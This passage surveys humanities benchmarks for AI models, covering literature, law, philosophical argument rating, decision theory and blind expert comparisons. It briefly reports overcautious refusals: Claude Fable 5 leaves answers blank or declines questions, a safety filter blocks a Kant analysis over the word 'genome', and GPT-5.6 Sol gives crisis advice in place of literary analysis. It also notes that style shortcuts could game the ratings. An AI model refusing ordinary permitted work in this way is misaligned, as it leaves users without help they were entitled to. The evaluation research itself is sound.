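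Scores on the essay task were much higher, with Qwen3-Max reaching 87.1. In one question, the model plays a candidate in the metropolitan examination of 1833 and writes an "eight-legged essay", a form with strict rules. It earns points for including the required opening sections and for arguing in the voice of a sage. It loses 60 points for writing forbidden characters, such as those in emperors' names, because a real candidate could be disqualified for this. These criteria mostly test whether a model knows the conventions of the genre and give little evidence of whether an examiner in 1833 would have admired the argument.

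### Literature, language and misleading questions

LALA, which appeared in October 2026, relies on human graders for its main results. Foster, McGillivray and colleagues (2026), in *The LALA Benchmark*, describe 236 questions by seven linguists, two philosophers and two literary scholars, each with the author's ideal answer. Six of these authors graded the responses of 17 models. They considered how fully a response covered the ideal answer, whether it was accurate and whether it was relevant, and gave an overall score of 0, 1 or 2:

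- 0 means little or no successful analysis;
- 1 means substantial analysis that is incomplete or partly wrong;
- 2 means a satisfactory analysis that covers the required points.

A model's result is its average score as a percentage of the maximum score of 2. A model could therefore score 50 per cent by answering half the questions perfectly or by giving a half-right answer to all of them.

Claude Fable 5 scored 72.3 per cent, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 64.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol 59.9. The best open-weight model, Gemma 4 31B, scored 51.1. Fable left six responses blank, which counted as zero. It scored 74.1 per cent on the 197 questions that every model answered. In a second run, safety filters blocked all of Fable's answers to a question whose author had inserted the word "genome" into a passage of Kant, so some of its lost marks don't reflect how well it reads.

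The 17 models averaged 35.1 per cent on literary analysis and 39.7 per cent across all subjects. The overall average was low because the group includes several small or old models. Two were base models, which are trained to continue text but not to answer questions, and they scored below 3 per cent overall. If they did equally badly on literature, excluding them would raise the literary average to about 39 per cent.

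Foster and colleagues give no literature scores for individual models, but they do break down results by the skills each question tests, grouping Fable, Gemini and Sol together. These three earned full credit on 73.3 per cent of the skill scores in logic, 61.1 per cent in linguistics and 52.5 per cent in "textuality", which covers literary analysis, the history of texts and questions with altered or misleading wording. The open-weight models with further training earned full credit on 27.4 per cent of the textuality scores. The leading models are therefore probably much better at literary analysis than the 35 per cent figure suggests, although textuality is the weakest of their three areas.

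Some of the literary questions contain a false premise. One quotes Othello's speech about Desdemona, "Excellent wretch! Perdition catch my soul, / But I do love thee", and asks how it demonstrates his jealous suspicions. According to the ideal answer, it doesn't, because Othello has no suspicions yet. The eighteenth-century critic Samuel Johnson also pointed out that "wretch" was a term of great tenderness. The 17 models together earned 10 of the 34 available points (29.4 per cent). They earned the same score on a question that asks how the word "honest" turns into unambiguous praise of Othello over the course of the play. The characters actually use the word mostly to describe Iago, who is deceiving them.

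This tests a skill that critics need, since an essay built on a mistake about the plot fails however well it is written. But the ideal answer also calls Othello's endearment "total and unambiguous", which is disputable. Earlier in the scene, Iago says he doesn't like seeing Cassio leave Desdemona, and in these lines Othello imagines a time when he no longer loves her. A critic could agree that Othello isn't jealous yet and still hear a warning in the speech. An answer that said so could earn 2 or 1, depending on how closely the grader followed the ideal answer.

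Another question presents Hamlet's soliloquy rewritten as a reply from an AI chatbot. The model has to recognise the original and explain how the new style changes its meaning and makes it a parody. All 17 models scored zero. GPT-5.6 Sol took the passage as a possible sign that the user was suicidal and offered crisis advice, which may be a reasonable precaution but doesn't analyse the text.

The wording of the question probably didn't cause the failure. Foster and colleagues had a model rephrase it ten times and used Sol, whose ranking of the models closely matched the human one, to grade the new answers. Sol gave 168 of the 170 answers zero and the other two partial credit. A second automated judge, Qwen3 14B, gave the same answers an average of 28.5 per cent, but it also gave full marks elsewhere to an invented explanation of a joke. Still, this is only one question. Every model failed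 eleven of the 236 questions, and those eleven can't show which model reads best.

The human graders' scores have weaknesses too. Only one person graded each answer, and that grader could see which model had written it. Foster and colleagues also report no human baseline, such as how a Shakespeare scholar would do on the linguistics questions or how often a second critic would produce the first one's ideal answer. Readers therefore can't tell whether 72 per cent is better or worse than a specialist would score.

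### Law examinations

*LEXam* (Fan, Ni and colleagues, 2025) contains 340 exams set by the University of Zurich's law faculty between 2016 and 2023, covering Swiss, European and international law. Of the 7,537 questions, 2,841 require a written answer in German or English and come with a reference answer. Some reference answers are only keywords, marked with a plus sign for a point the student should affirm, a minus sign for a point the student should deny, and both signs where either position is acceptable if well argued.

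Three automated judges compare each response with the reference answer and score it from 0 to 1, and the lowest score counts. This prevents a single judge that scores too high from raising a model's result, for instance by favouring answers from models in its own family. Fan and colleagues checked these judges against three legal experts before relying on them.

GPT-5 came first with 70.2 out of 100, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro with 67.4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with 62.9. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, scored 10.0. Models did better on international law and general legal questions than on specifically Swiss law. They also did better in English than in German, but the questions in each language come from different examinations, so the difference may not be due to language.

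Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 55.4, 12 points below its predecessor, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet did no better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Gemini probably didn't become that much worse at law. The judges must penalise most material that isn't in the reference answer, so the newer model may have lost marks by adding more or by organising its answers differently.

A score of 70 is also not a Zurich grade. Institutional restrictions kept students' results out of the benchmark, and Fan and colleagues measured human performance in a separate experiment. The models' scores alone don't show whether GPT-5 would have barely passed or ranked first in the class.

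Most of the newer legal benchmarks use detailed rubrics. LexRubric, which covers Chinese legal consultations and examinations, has 12,337 criteria written by experts, according to Nagl. BenGER tests the German case solution, in which the writer states each legal question, sets out what the law requires and applies it to the facts. Its graders use a reference solution and ten general criteria.

Grading against detailed criteria can still miss fundamental errors. Nagl describes a Polish study in which AI models wrote three judgments for the examination that selects members of the country's public procurement appeals board. The official committee failed all three for fundamental errors, giving them between 8 and 37 points out of 100. An automated grader had the committee's criteria and the correct legal analysis, yet it gave the same judgments 85 to 90 points. One likely reason is that adding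 up points lets many competent passages outweigh one error that would make the judgment useless. A rubric could name such errors in advance and deduct heavily for them, but the study didn't test this.

### When a good answer differs from the reference

*NitiBench+* (2026), a benchmark of Thai legal questions, scores essays out of 10 using the Thai Bar Council's marking rules. A well-reasoned response earns 7 or 8 points if it reaches the same result as the reference answer, and between 2 and 4 if it doesn't. This is fair if the law is settled. But if two courts of the same rank have disagreed, as in the earlier example of a sale of land by email, a response can lose half the marks for following the court that the reference answer did not.

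Nagl explains that in examinations that control entry to a profession, German law forbids examiners from marking a defensible solution as wrong if the candidate has argued it consistently and with weighty reasons, though they may give it a lower mark if the argument is weak. They also may not penalise a mistake again in later steps that follow from it. Nagl found no study that had tested an automated grader on either rule.

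Fan and colleagues only partly protect rival views from being penalised. The judges must accept either position where the professor says both are acceptable. Otherwise, they should assume that the reference answer contains everything a perfect answer needs, and they should generally penalise departures from it unless they are certain that these are legally correct and relevant.

One of the sample questions shows the risk. A and B live in Switzerland and C lives in France. Under their contract, disputes go either to arbitration in Switzerland or to the French courts. B wants to start arbitration against A, and the question is whether Switzerland's Private International Law Act governs the validity of this clause. The Act applies only if at least one party lives abroad. The reference answer follows the Swiss Federal Supreme Court, which counted only the parties to the proceedings. On that reading,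 the Act doesn't apply, because A and B both live in Switzerland. The professor notes that this reading is disputed, because one could instead count everyone who signed the contract, including C.

Since January 2021, however, the Act has expressly counted the parties to the arbitration agreement, so the disputed view is now the law on this point. A model that applies the current rule would contradict the reference answer. The sample model response concludes that the Act applies, but it relies on the wrong article and doesn't mention where the parties live, so it deserves little credit under either version of the rule.

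*Can LLMs Act as Historians?* deals with disagreement mainly through its choice of questions. It lists several views on some unsettled points, follows the mainstream consensus elsewhere, and excludes questions too contested for stable criteria. This makes the marking fairer but removes many of the questions that historians argue about, so a high score would not show that a model can handle a live dispute.

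Foster and colleagues gave their graders more freedom. About 50 of the ideal answers are only examples of a correct answer, and for these the graders judged the response against the question. On literary questions with several reasonable interpretations, the graders checked whether the response addressed the points the question's author considered necessary, so the grade still depended on the author's judgment.

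Sol's separate grades for each criterion give some idea of how much this matters. On literary analysis, the models averaged 84 per cent for relevance, 37 per cent for accuracy and 28 per cent for coverage of the ideal answer. A good but unexpected reading would lose marks mainly on coverage, which had the lowest average. But accuracy was also low, so such readings probably explain only part of the lost marks, unless Sol counted disagreement with the ideal answer as an error.

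An ideal answer can also require two readings where a model has good reason to choose one. In a LALA question, one speaker announces a great deal of backstory and the other replies, "Drop the lore man." Full credit requires explaining that this could mean either "tell me the backstory" or "leave it out". DeepSeek-R1 chose the second meaning. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview chose the first, mentioning the alternative but rejecting it. Gemini's reading is arguably the best one, since "drop the lore" in current slang usually invites someone to tell the story, but it doesn't meet the requirement for full credit. The 17 models averaged 11.8 per cent on this question.

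Some evidence from law suggests that automated judges handle unusual answers badly. In BenGER, according to Nagl, the judge disagreed with human graders most about presentation and about results reached by a different route from the reference solution. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) gave 26 models essays from the Thai bar examination, along with the questions and official answers, and asked them to mark the essays by the Bar Council's rules. On points the rules didn't cover and the human examiners disagreed about, 22 of the 26 models gave scores in or near the majority's range, and none reproduced the minority's defensible view. The examiners disagreed about how to mark the same response, so the study doesn't directly test rival legal arguments. But it suggests that a panel of models could agree closely while leaving out a view that some experts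 hold.

One remedy is to write criteria that reward an argument regardless of its conclusion. This works well when the disagreement affects only the result, but some conclusions change what the rest of the answer has to cover. Suppose a legal problem has a first part worth four points and a second part worth six, which arises only if the answer to the first is yes. A candidate who gives good reasons for answering no has nothing to say about the second part. Marking the response out of ten limits it to 40 per cent, whereas marking it out of four could give full marks for much less work. Nagl proposes that rubrics include separate paths for such answers and that examiners decide how to make the totals comparable. Answers that follow an unforeseen path would go to the examiner.

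For literature, Hershcovich and colleagues propose collecting reference interpretations from several scholars and keeping each scholar's assessment and reasons instead of reducing them to a majority verdict. A model could then score well with either of the two readings of the Blixen story. The proposal still needs testing, and it would take more of the scholars' time. If a model offered a third reading that neither scholar had thought of, a grader would still need to check it against the evidence in the story.

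## Judging philosophical arguments instead of conclusions

Philosophers who disagree about whether utilitarianism is true can often agree that a particular objection to it is bad. A reference answer to the question "Is utilitarianism true?", by contrast, would satisfy only the philosophers who already agreed with it. Emery Cooper, Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, therefore test how well models judge objections. Their dataset, LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation), consists of texts that defend a position, objections to those texts, and experts' ratings of the objections. A model rates the same objections and scores well if its ratings match the experts'.

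Cooper and colleagues find it hard to explain in theory why arguments should be easier to judge than conclusions, so they rely on experience. Few big debates in philosophy have ended, yet both sides often accept that certain arguments are important, and textbooks mostly teach arguments. This supports only part of the claim. A utilitarian and a Kantian can agree that the trolley problem, in which someone can save several people by causing another's death, matters to ethics, but they may still disagree about how much it weakens utilitarianism.

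Objections are easier to judge when each is tied to a particular text. For the objection from infinite well-being, one only has to decide how much it weakens the argument in that text, not how good it is in general. The texts come from books, magazines, blogs, philosophy students' coursework and other sources, and models wrote some of them. They cover subjects including decision theory, ethics, the philosophy of mind, politics and AI safety.

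### Seven ratings for each objection

Raters give every objection seven scores between 0 and 1:

- centrality: how much the position would suffer if the claims under attack were false;
- strength: how far the objection refutes those claims;
- correctness: how much of what the objection says is true;
- clarity: how precisely a careful reader can work out what it means;
- dead weight: how much of it contributes nothing to the argument;
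- single issue: whether it keeps to one point;
- overall: how good it is, all things considered.

Centrality and strength are proportions. Suppose a text's position is that Z is 75 per cent likely, because X and Y each have an independent 50 per cent chance of being true and either one would establish Z. An objection that attacks only X could at most lower the probability of Z to 50 per cent, a fall of one third, so the objection's centrality is about 0.33. Multiplying centrality by strength gives the share of the whole position that the objection refutes.

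Raters often divide credit differently between centrality and strength. One text in the dataset praises approval voting, in which people vote for as many candidates as they like, because it lets them vote honestly without thinking about strategy. The objection describes a voter, Alice, who likes A and B almost equally and hates C. If Alice is confident that C will lose but fears that B could beat A, she should vote only for A, so she has to think about strategy after all. Cooper gave this objection 0.50 for centrality and 0.67 for strength, while another rater, Lukas Finnveden, gave it 0.34 and 0.94. The products are almost the same (0.34 and 0.32), and both raters gave an overall score of 0.35. Cooper and colleagues therefore use only the product when they score models.

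The overall score starts from that product, and raters then adjust it for insight, clarity and mistakes. A perfect refutation in a rambling text full of errors might get only 0.5. Several rules keep weak objections from earning credit. Saying that most philosophers reject dualism, the view that mind and body are distinct, earns nothing for strength unless the objection also gives a reason to reject it. Saying that a policy could have downsides, without naming any, also earns nothing. An objection that refutes only one of two equally plausible readings of a text should score very low.

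### Aunt Dahlia's beliefs

Many philosophers hold that nobody can derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises, or an "ought" from an "is". One text in LMCA claims to do it, with characters from P. G. Wodehouse's comic novels:

1. One of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs is that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
2. Everything that Aunt Dahlia believes is true.
3. So Bertie has a moral duty to marry Madeline.

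According to the text, both premises are factual, because the first is about what someone believes and the second is that her beliefs are true. The conclusion follows from them and is a moral claim.

One objection is that premise 1 already contains an "ought". This is tempting but wrong. Premise 1 only reports a belief, and a person who thinks that there are no moral obligations at all could accept it, just as someone who doesn't believe in ghosts can accept that Aunt Dahlia does. Three experts rated this objection, and so did Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model from 2025:

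| Rating | Cooper | Oesterheld | Nguyen | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centrality | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Strength | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.9 |
| Correctness | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 1.0 |
| Clarity | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Dead weight | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.0 |
| Single issue | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Overall | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.9 |

Claude came close to the right answer in its written reasoning. It noted that premise 1 describes a belief and called the premise "grammatically descriptive", but then decided that the premise "smuggles in normative content". Perhaps it raised this objection because it resembles a familiar and often correct complaint about arguments of this kind. Cooper and colleagues list this among the model's largest mistakes and call it a fairly typical failure, in which a model reaches a wrong conclusion without much thought. When they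 put worked examples in the prompt, models reasoned more thoroughly and avoided some of these errors.

A better objection targets premise 2. The argument can reach a conclusion about Bertie only if this premise implies that we ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia believes we ought to do, which is a moral claim. The same three experts gave this objection overall scores of 1.00, 0.95 and 1.00.

Even these ratings can be disputed. All three experts gave the second objection full marks for strength, but a defender of the argument could reply that premise 2 alone commits nobody to any moral claim, since Aunt Dahlia might have had no moral beliefs. The experts also gave the first objection little or nothing for correctness, although it is right that the argument is logically valid. Experts could reasonably give slightly different ratings, but the test depends on their being able to recognise an error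 as large as giving the first objection 0.9.

### Turning ratings into a score

The simplest way to compare a model with the experts is to measure how far apart their ratings are, but this works badly. By mean squared error, a standard measure of this gap, only a few frontier models do better than a program that gives every objection the dataset's average overall rating, which is a little over 0.3. That program ignores the content of the objections, and a model that ranks them well can still do worse if its ratings are too high or too extreme.

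In the paper, Cooper and colleagues therefore prefer to ask whether a model puts two objections to the same text in the right order. They call their measure the weighted pairwise ranking error. If the expert's overall ratings are r₁ and r₂, and r₁ is higher, the model's loss is:

- 0 if it also rates the first objection higher;
- (r₁ − r₂)/2 if it rates them equally;
- r₁ − r₂ if it reverses them.

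If the expert rates two objections 0.45 and 0.43, reversing them gives a loss of 0.02 and a tie gives a loss of 0.01. Reversing the two objections about Aunt Dahlia would give a loss of 1.00 on Cooper's ratings, fifty times as much. The smaller loss is sensible because a gap of 0.02 may be little more than noise in the expert's rating. The overall loss is the average over the pairs for each text, then over all the texts.

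GPT-5 had the lowest average loss, 0.080, which is a little less than half the 0.173 for random ratings. Claude Opus 4 scored 0.099 and GPT-4o 0.146, while a few small models did no better than chance. The margins of error were about 0.02, too wide to separate GPT-5 from OpenAI's o3-pro, which scored 0.083.

Ranking leaves out texts with only one objection and doesn't test whether a model can judge how good an objection is in absolute terms. A second measure, a weighted sum of the errors in a model's ratings, covers both. The error in the overall rating has a weight of 0.5, the error in the product of centrality and strength has a weight of 0.2, and the errors in the remaining ratings share the other 0.3. For objections that the expert found very unclear, only clarity and the overall rating count. Measured against Cooper's ratings, Claude Opus 4's mistake about Aunt Dahlia adds 0.5 × 0.9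 for the overall rating, 0.2 × 0.9 for the product and 0.1 × 1.0 for correctness, or 0.73 in total. Claude Opus 4's average error over the dataset was 0.242, and GPT-5's was 0.211.

These results come from the version of LMCA in the September 2025 paper, which had 951 rated objections to 442 texts. The 2026 version has 1,461 objections to 560 texts, with 2,140 ratings in all. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, its headline score is the Pearson correlation between a model's overall ratings and the average of the experts' ratings, multiplied by 100. Scores from the two versions can't be compared directly, and higher is now better, whereas lower was better in the 2025 version.

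This removes one of the problems with measuring distance, since consistently generous marking doesn't affect a correlation. However, the new score pools the objections to all the texts, so a model can gain by giving lower marks to the objections to a text where they are generally worse, or to a kind of writing that tends to get low marks. The ranking measure gives no credit for the first and probably less for the second.

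### Consistent beliefs and Newcomb's problem

*Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) combines LMCA with two other tests of conceptual reasoning (reasoning about questions such as whether utilitarianism is true). Each of those two tests avoids the need for a verdict on such questions in a different way.

ACCoRD (Assessment of Consistency in Conceptual Reasoning Domains) checks whether a model's opinions are consistent with each other. Suppose one copy of a model says there is a 30 per cent chance that insects are conscious, and another says there is a 40 per cent chance that they are conscious and feel pain. Nobody knows the true probabilities, but these estimates can't both be right, because insects can't be more likely to be conscious and feel pain than to be conscious at all. In other items, models rank options by preference. Models generated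 nearly 14,000 consistency checks of 18 types. Cooper and colleagues reviewed and approved 567 of them, and only those count towards the index.

Checking for consistency can reveal that something has gone wrong, but a model can be consistent without its beliefs being sensible. It could get full marks if it were certain that every stone is conscious and drew all the right consequences. A model could also satisfy the rule about insects by answering "50 per cent" to everything, although the variety of rules should make that trick less useful.

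Studies of other tests support treating inconsistency as a warning sign but not a complete measure of reasoning. *Latent Coherence* (2026) tested whether seven frontier models followed the law of total probability, which requires the chance of an event to equal the average of its chances under each possible circumstance, weighted by how likely each circumstance is. Persistent violations tended to go with wrong answers. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (2026) reports that larger models are not always more consistent than smaller ones, but warns against concluding that the larger models reason worse overall.

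DTBench (Decision Theory Benchmark) is a closed-answer test whose questions resemble Newcomb's problem. In that problem, a reliable predictor lets you take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and a clear box containing $1,000. The closed box contains $1 million if the predictor predicted that you would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that you would take both. Philosophers have argued for decades about which option to choose.

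But they can agree on what each theory recommends. Evidential decision theory judges an action by what you should expect if you learned that you had done it. If the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, people who take only the closed box can expect 0.99 × $1,000,000, or $990,000. People who take both can expect $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000, or $11,000, so the theory recommends taking only the closed box. Causal decision theory judges an action only by what it causes. Your choice can't change what is already in the closed box, and taking both boxes gives you $1,000 more either way, so this theory recommends taking both.

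These problems have some practical relevance to language models, which may have to deal with copies of themselves or with people who can predict their behaviour accurately. According to Epoch AI, DTBench has 537 questions, most of them original and written by Oesterheld, who has published on decision theory. Of these, 407 have an objectively correct answer, and a model would get 40 per cent of them right by guessing. The other 130 ask about a model's own attitudes, such as whether it would take one box or two, and don't affect its score.

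### The Conceptual Reasoning Index

LMCA makes up 60 per cent of the index, and ACCoRD and DTBench 20 per cent each. Each scale runs from 0 for random guessing to 100 for the highest possible score. On LMCA, though, a score of 100 would require a model to reproduce the experts' ratings exactly, including their slips and arbitrary choices. From the level of agreement among the experts, Cooper and colleagues estimate that a model with perfect judgment would score about 85. This is LMCA's ceiling, the highest score that a perfect answerer could expect given the noise in the experts' grades. The other two tests have ceilings of about 100, so the ceiling for the whole index is:

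0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 51 + 20 + 20 = 91

If the estimate for LMCA were wrong by five points, the index's ceiling would move by three.

On 10 August 2026, Claude Opus 5 had the highest score, 73.6, with a margin of error of 2.1 points. That is more than 17 points below the ceiling. Stronger models have appeared since, including Claude Opus 5.5, so the best current score is probably higher.

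Opus 5's total also implies a minimum score on LMCA, which tests its judgment of arguments. Full marks on ACCoRD and DTBench would contribute 40 points, leaving 33.6 to come from LMCA. Because LMCA has a weight of 0.6, Opus 5 must have scored at least 56 on it (33.6/0.6), out of a realistic maximum of 85, and higher if it lost marks on the other two tests.

DTBench makes up a fifth of the index but no longer does much to distinguish the leading models. Claude Fable 5 answered 98 per cent of its questions correctly. Cooper and colleagues plan to retire tests when the top models' scores are too close to the maximum to tell them apart, add new tests and perhaps change the weights, so a model's score in a later edition may not be comparable with 73.6.

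Fable 5 scored lower than Opus 5 on the index, even though it leads Anthropic's other models on many outside benchmarks. The ability to judge arguments may therefore be partly separate from general ability. The evidence is weak, however, because Fable 5 declined to answer some questions, and Cooper and colleagues used Opus 5's answers to those questions instead.

### One rater and a narrow range of topics

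Emery Cooper rated 946 of the 951 objections in the paper and 1,445 of the 1,461 in the 2026 version. Cooper was the only rater for many of them, so a model's LMCA score largely measures how well the model predicts one person's judgment. Cooper and colleagues reply that when other researchers independently rated the same objections, they agreed with one another much more closely than models agreed with them. This makes it unlikely that the ratings reflect only one person's taste. But the other raters are colleagues with similar interests, and Cooper's team accepts that different raters might have produced different results.

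Some objections can't be rated without taking sides on a philosophical question. One text argues that choosing a deaf embryo in fertility treatment is morally similar to deafening a newborn baby. An objection to this relies on the view that an act is wrong only if it makes things worse for somebody. The deaf child would otherwise never have existed, so on this view choosing the embryo harms no one, whereas deafening a baby harms the baby. Many people find the view intuitive, but philosophers have well-known arguments against it, and a rater who takes those arguments into account will give the objection a lower score. Cooper and colleagues tried to strike a balance but did not always agree on where it lay. Still, they found that conflicting interpretations of the texts caused much more disagreement than conflicting philosophical views did.

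Cooper also rechecked the ratings that differed most from those of the strongest models. This probably removed real mistakes, but it may make the models look slightly better than they are, because Cooper would not have rechecked mistakes that the models shared.

The topics reflect Cooper and colleagues' aim of having models help with research on the risks of AI. Much of that research depends on argument because experiments are unavailable. Cooper notes on the forum LessWrong that AI systems more capable than any human have no obvious precedent, and that people may have to get some decisions right the first time. In *A Basic Case Against Differentially Accelerating Conceptual Reasoning*, williawa (2026) disagrees with this aim, arguing that current models are safe in large part because they are weak at this kind of reasoning.

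LMCA covers a narrow part of the humanities. It suits analytic philosophy, which often uses short, explicit arguments like the one about Aunt Dahlia. Raters must read each text fairly literally, with as little interpretation as possible, whereas a Kant scholar may spend years working out what a difficult passage means before asking whether it is right. Historians have to weigh testimony, but LMCA gives no strength to an appeal to authority. A high score would suggest that a model could referee a debate about free will, but it would be little evidence of how well the model reads *Constab Ballads* or the Lexington depositions.

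### Style, and the ability to write an objection

Models wrote 478 of the paper's 951 objections, and most of these were weak. The long objections that Cooper and colleagues wrote were almost always strong. A model could therefore score well by giving low marks to anything that sounds machine-written and high marks to long passages in the researchers' style. Cooper and colleagues raise this problem and suspect that a high score would not be hard to get in such "meaningless ways".

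They partly countered it by adding machine-written objections that their best automated judges disagreed about, and others that the judges had rated highly, whether rightly or wrongly. A model that relied on style would often misjudge these. The danger is probably greatest for a model trained on the ratings, as in *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, because training would reward any shortcut that predicted them. A model never exposed to the ratings is less likely to score prose highly just because it is long and human-written. It would be useful to check how well a simple program could predict the ratings from length and style alone.

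People who can spot a bad argument can't always write a good one, and the index includes no test of writing. Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026) came a little closer to testing it in *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?* They took arguments from Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy articles on three theories of ethics and asked models to supply either the missing conclusion or the missing premises. One of the arguments involves an imaginary machine that guarantees a life of maximum pleasure cut off from reality. If pleasure and pain were all that mattered, refusing the machine would be irrational. Refusing isn't irrational, so pleasure is not the only thing of intrinsic value.

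The twelve models scored between 0.39 and 0.51 on F1, a measure that combines precision (the share of the model's claims that are right) and recall (the share of the right claims that it gives):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A model that offers four conclusions, only one of them correct, has a precision of 0.25 and a recall of 1, so it scores only 0.4. Models often listed too many claims. When Kierans and colleagues told them how many premises to supply, Claude Opus 4.5's score on those questions rose from 0.51 to 0.66, so much of the apparent weakness came from the format. On questions about conclusions, removing the encyclopedia's text barely lowered scores and often raised them, which suggests that the models had already learned these arguments. Reconstructing a famous argument from memory is much easier than coming up with a new one.

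Cooper and colleagues have a way to test the harder skill and hope to add it to the index. One model writes a new objection to a text that already has, say, three rated ones. A second model rates the new objection, given the rubric and the rated objections as examples. They report that these ratings are fairly accurate. The method still depends on the second model's judgment, and it works worst when both models are prone to the same mistake. For example, if one model wrote that premise 1 about Aunt Dahlia already contains an "ought", a judge like Claude Opus 4 might well give it 0.9.

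## Blind comparisons between AI and expert answers

In a blind comparison, readers judge a model's answer against an expert's without knowing who wrote each one. Hiding authorship matters because many readers rate an answer lower simply because they think AI wrote it. In *It Cannot Be Right If It Was Written by AI* (2024), lawyers and law students gave a legal document lower ratings when it was labeled as AI-written.

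In a blind comparison, readers may be asked to choose the better answer or to identify the expert's. Choosing the better answer measures their preference, and they may prefer an answer with a mistake they missed. Identifying the expert's answer tests whether they can tell the two apart, and they may fail because both answers are poor. Neither task establishes that an answer is correct, which requires a separate check.

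### Picking out Dennett's answer

*Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* (Schwitzgebel and colleagues, 2023) reports an early test of whether people could tell a philosopher's answers from an AI model's. The researchers further trained GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, on the works of Daniel Dennett, an American philosopher best known for his writing on consciousness. They put ten philosophical questions to Dennett and then to the model, and kept four of the model's answers to each question without selecting the best ones. Participants saw all five answers to each question and tried to pick Dennett's, so guessing would succeed 20 per cent of the time.

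The 25 experts on Dennett's work correctly picked his answers from among the model's 51 per cent of the time. Schwitzgebel and colleagues had predicted 80 per cent. The 302 readers of philosophy blogs did about as well as the experts, while the 98 ordinary participants were close to chance. On two of the ten questions, experts chose one of the model's answers more often than Dennett's own.

With five options, a score of 51 per cent is well above the 20 per cent expected from guessing, though with two options it would be about chance. Suppose the experts recognised Dennett's answer in a share k of cases and guessed at random in the rest. Then k + 0.2(1 − k) = 0.51, so on this simple assumption they recognised his answer about 39 per cent of the time. Their task was also harder than choosing between two texts, because they could be misled if any one of the model's four answers sounded more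 like Dennett than his own did.

Other authors have read more into the study. Eva, Hadsell and Huitt, in *Publishing Robots*, cite it just before asserting that AI can already emulate analytic philosophers in a "passable and compelling way". *From Text to Discovery* (2026), a review of AI in research, cites it as evidence of how convincingly language models replicate philosophical reasoning. The study is good evidence that GPT-3 could imitate a philosopher over a short passage, but very little evidence that it could do philosophy, because the experts had to pick out Dennett's answer, not the best-argued one. A model could pass by reusing his favourite examples in an argument that doesn't work, or might fail with a better argument than Dennett's because it didn't sound like him.

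### Contracts professors judge their colleagues

A larger study asked experts which answer they preferred. Salinas, Frieders and colleagues (2026), in *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers*, a project led by Julian Nyarko of Stanford Law School, recruited 16 professors from 14 US law schools. All of them taught first-year contract law from the same casebook, a collection of court decisions and other materials. The professors wrote questions of the kind that students ask after class, and the researchers chose 40, ten of each type:

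- recalling a case or statute, such as the facts of a dispute over a roofing contract;
- explaining a doctrine, such as whether a counteroffer ends the original offer;
- hypotheticals, such as whether someone who promises $10,000 to the winner of a swim to Alcatraz can withdraw the offer when the swimmers are halfway there;
- policy, such as why contract law disfavours punitive damages.

Each professor then answered ten questions that colleagues had written. Two Google systems answered all 40 questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro had no reference material, while NotebookLM, which runs largely on the same model, could consult the casebook. Both were frontier systems when the professors judged the answers in August 2025, but Google and its rivals have since released much stronger models.

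Salinas and colleagues tried to make the AI and expert answers look alike. The professors had supplied sample answers with their questions. These answers averaged about 90 words, and half were between 50 and 108 words long. The researchers therefore told the models to write 50 to 108 words, ideally about 90, and never more than 155. They also told the models to avoid bullet points and filler, not to restate the question, and not to sound as if they had done research. They made the typography uniform but left in phrases such as "great question", because the professors used them too.

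The professors then became judges. Each saw between 150 and 200 pairs of answers, never including their own, and chose the one they would rather give a student. They could not declare a tie. They could also flag an answer as so poor that it would harm a student's learning. This produced 2,918 comparisons, some of them between the two AI systems. In the pairs that set AI against a professor, the AI answer won about 75 per cent of the time:

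| Author of the answer | Share of AI–professor pairs won (%) | Average share of judges who flagged an answer as harmful (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.9 | 3.4 |
| NotebookLM | 74.8 | 3.6 |
| Professors, average | 24.7 | 12.1 |
| Professors, lowest to highest | 3.0–51.2 | 1.0–39.8 |

Every judge preferred the AI answers overall. The judge who chose them least often did so 56 per cent of the time, and the median judge 76 per cent. The type of question made little difference. Gemini won 74 per cent of its comparisons on hypotheticals, its weakest category, and 77 per cent on recalling cases and statutes, its strongest. NotebookLM won between 73 and 77 per cent in the same two categories.

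The professors differed from one another far more than the two AI systems did. One won only 3 per cent of comparisons with the AI systems, while another won 51 per cent, so a study that recruited only the second professor would have found experts and AI about even. Harm flags varied just as widely. On average, 40 per cent of judges flagged the most-flagged professor's answers. The average for the other fifteen was still about 10 per cent, roughly three times the rate for AI. The lowest rate for any professor was 1 per cent, below that of either system.

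Simple win rates can mislead when contestants face different opponents on different questions. Salinas and colleagues therefore also fitted a Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method common in sports rankings, which gives each contestant a strength, s, such that:

probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^(s_B − s_A))

Two sides of equal strength each have a 50 per cent chance of winning a comparison, and a side with an advantage of about 1.1 has a 75 per cent chance. On this scale Gemini ranked first, the best professor second and NotebookLM third, though the gap between Gemini and the professor was not statistically significant.

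The sixteen professors volunteered from a pool of sixty who had recently taught from the casebook. Fifteen had tenure and six taught at one of the country's top 14 law schools, so they were not a weak sample. They are probably co-authors of the paper, because it has sixteen authors from outside Stanford, at fourteen institutions. This is a less serious problem than it would otherwise be, because they did not know whose answers they were reading and had nothing to gain if the AI's answers beat theirs.

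### Whether the preferred answers were right

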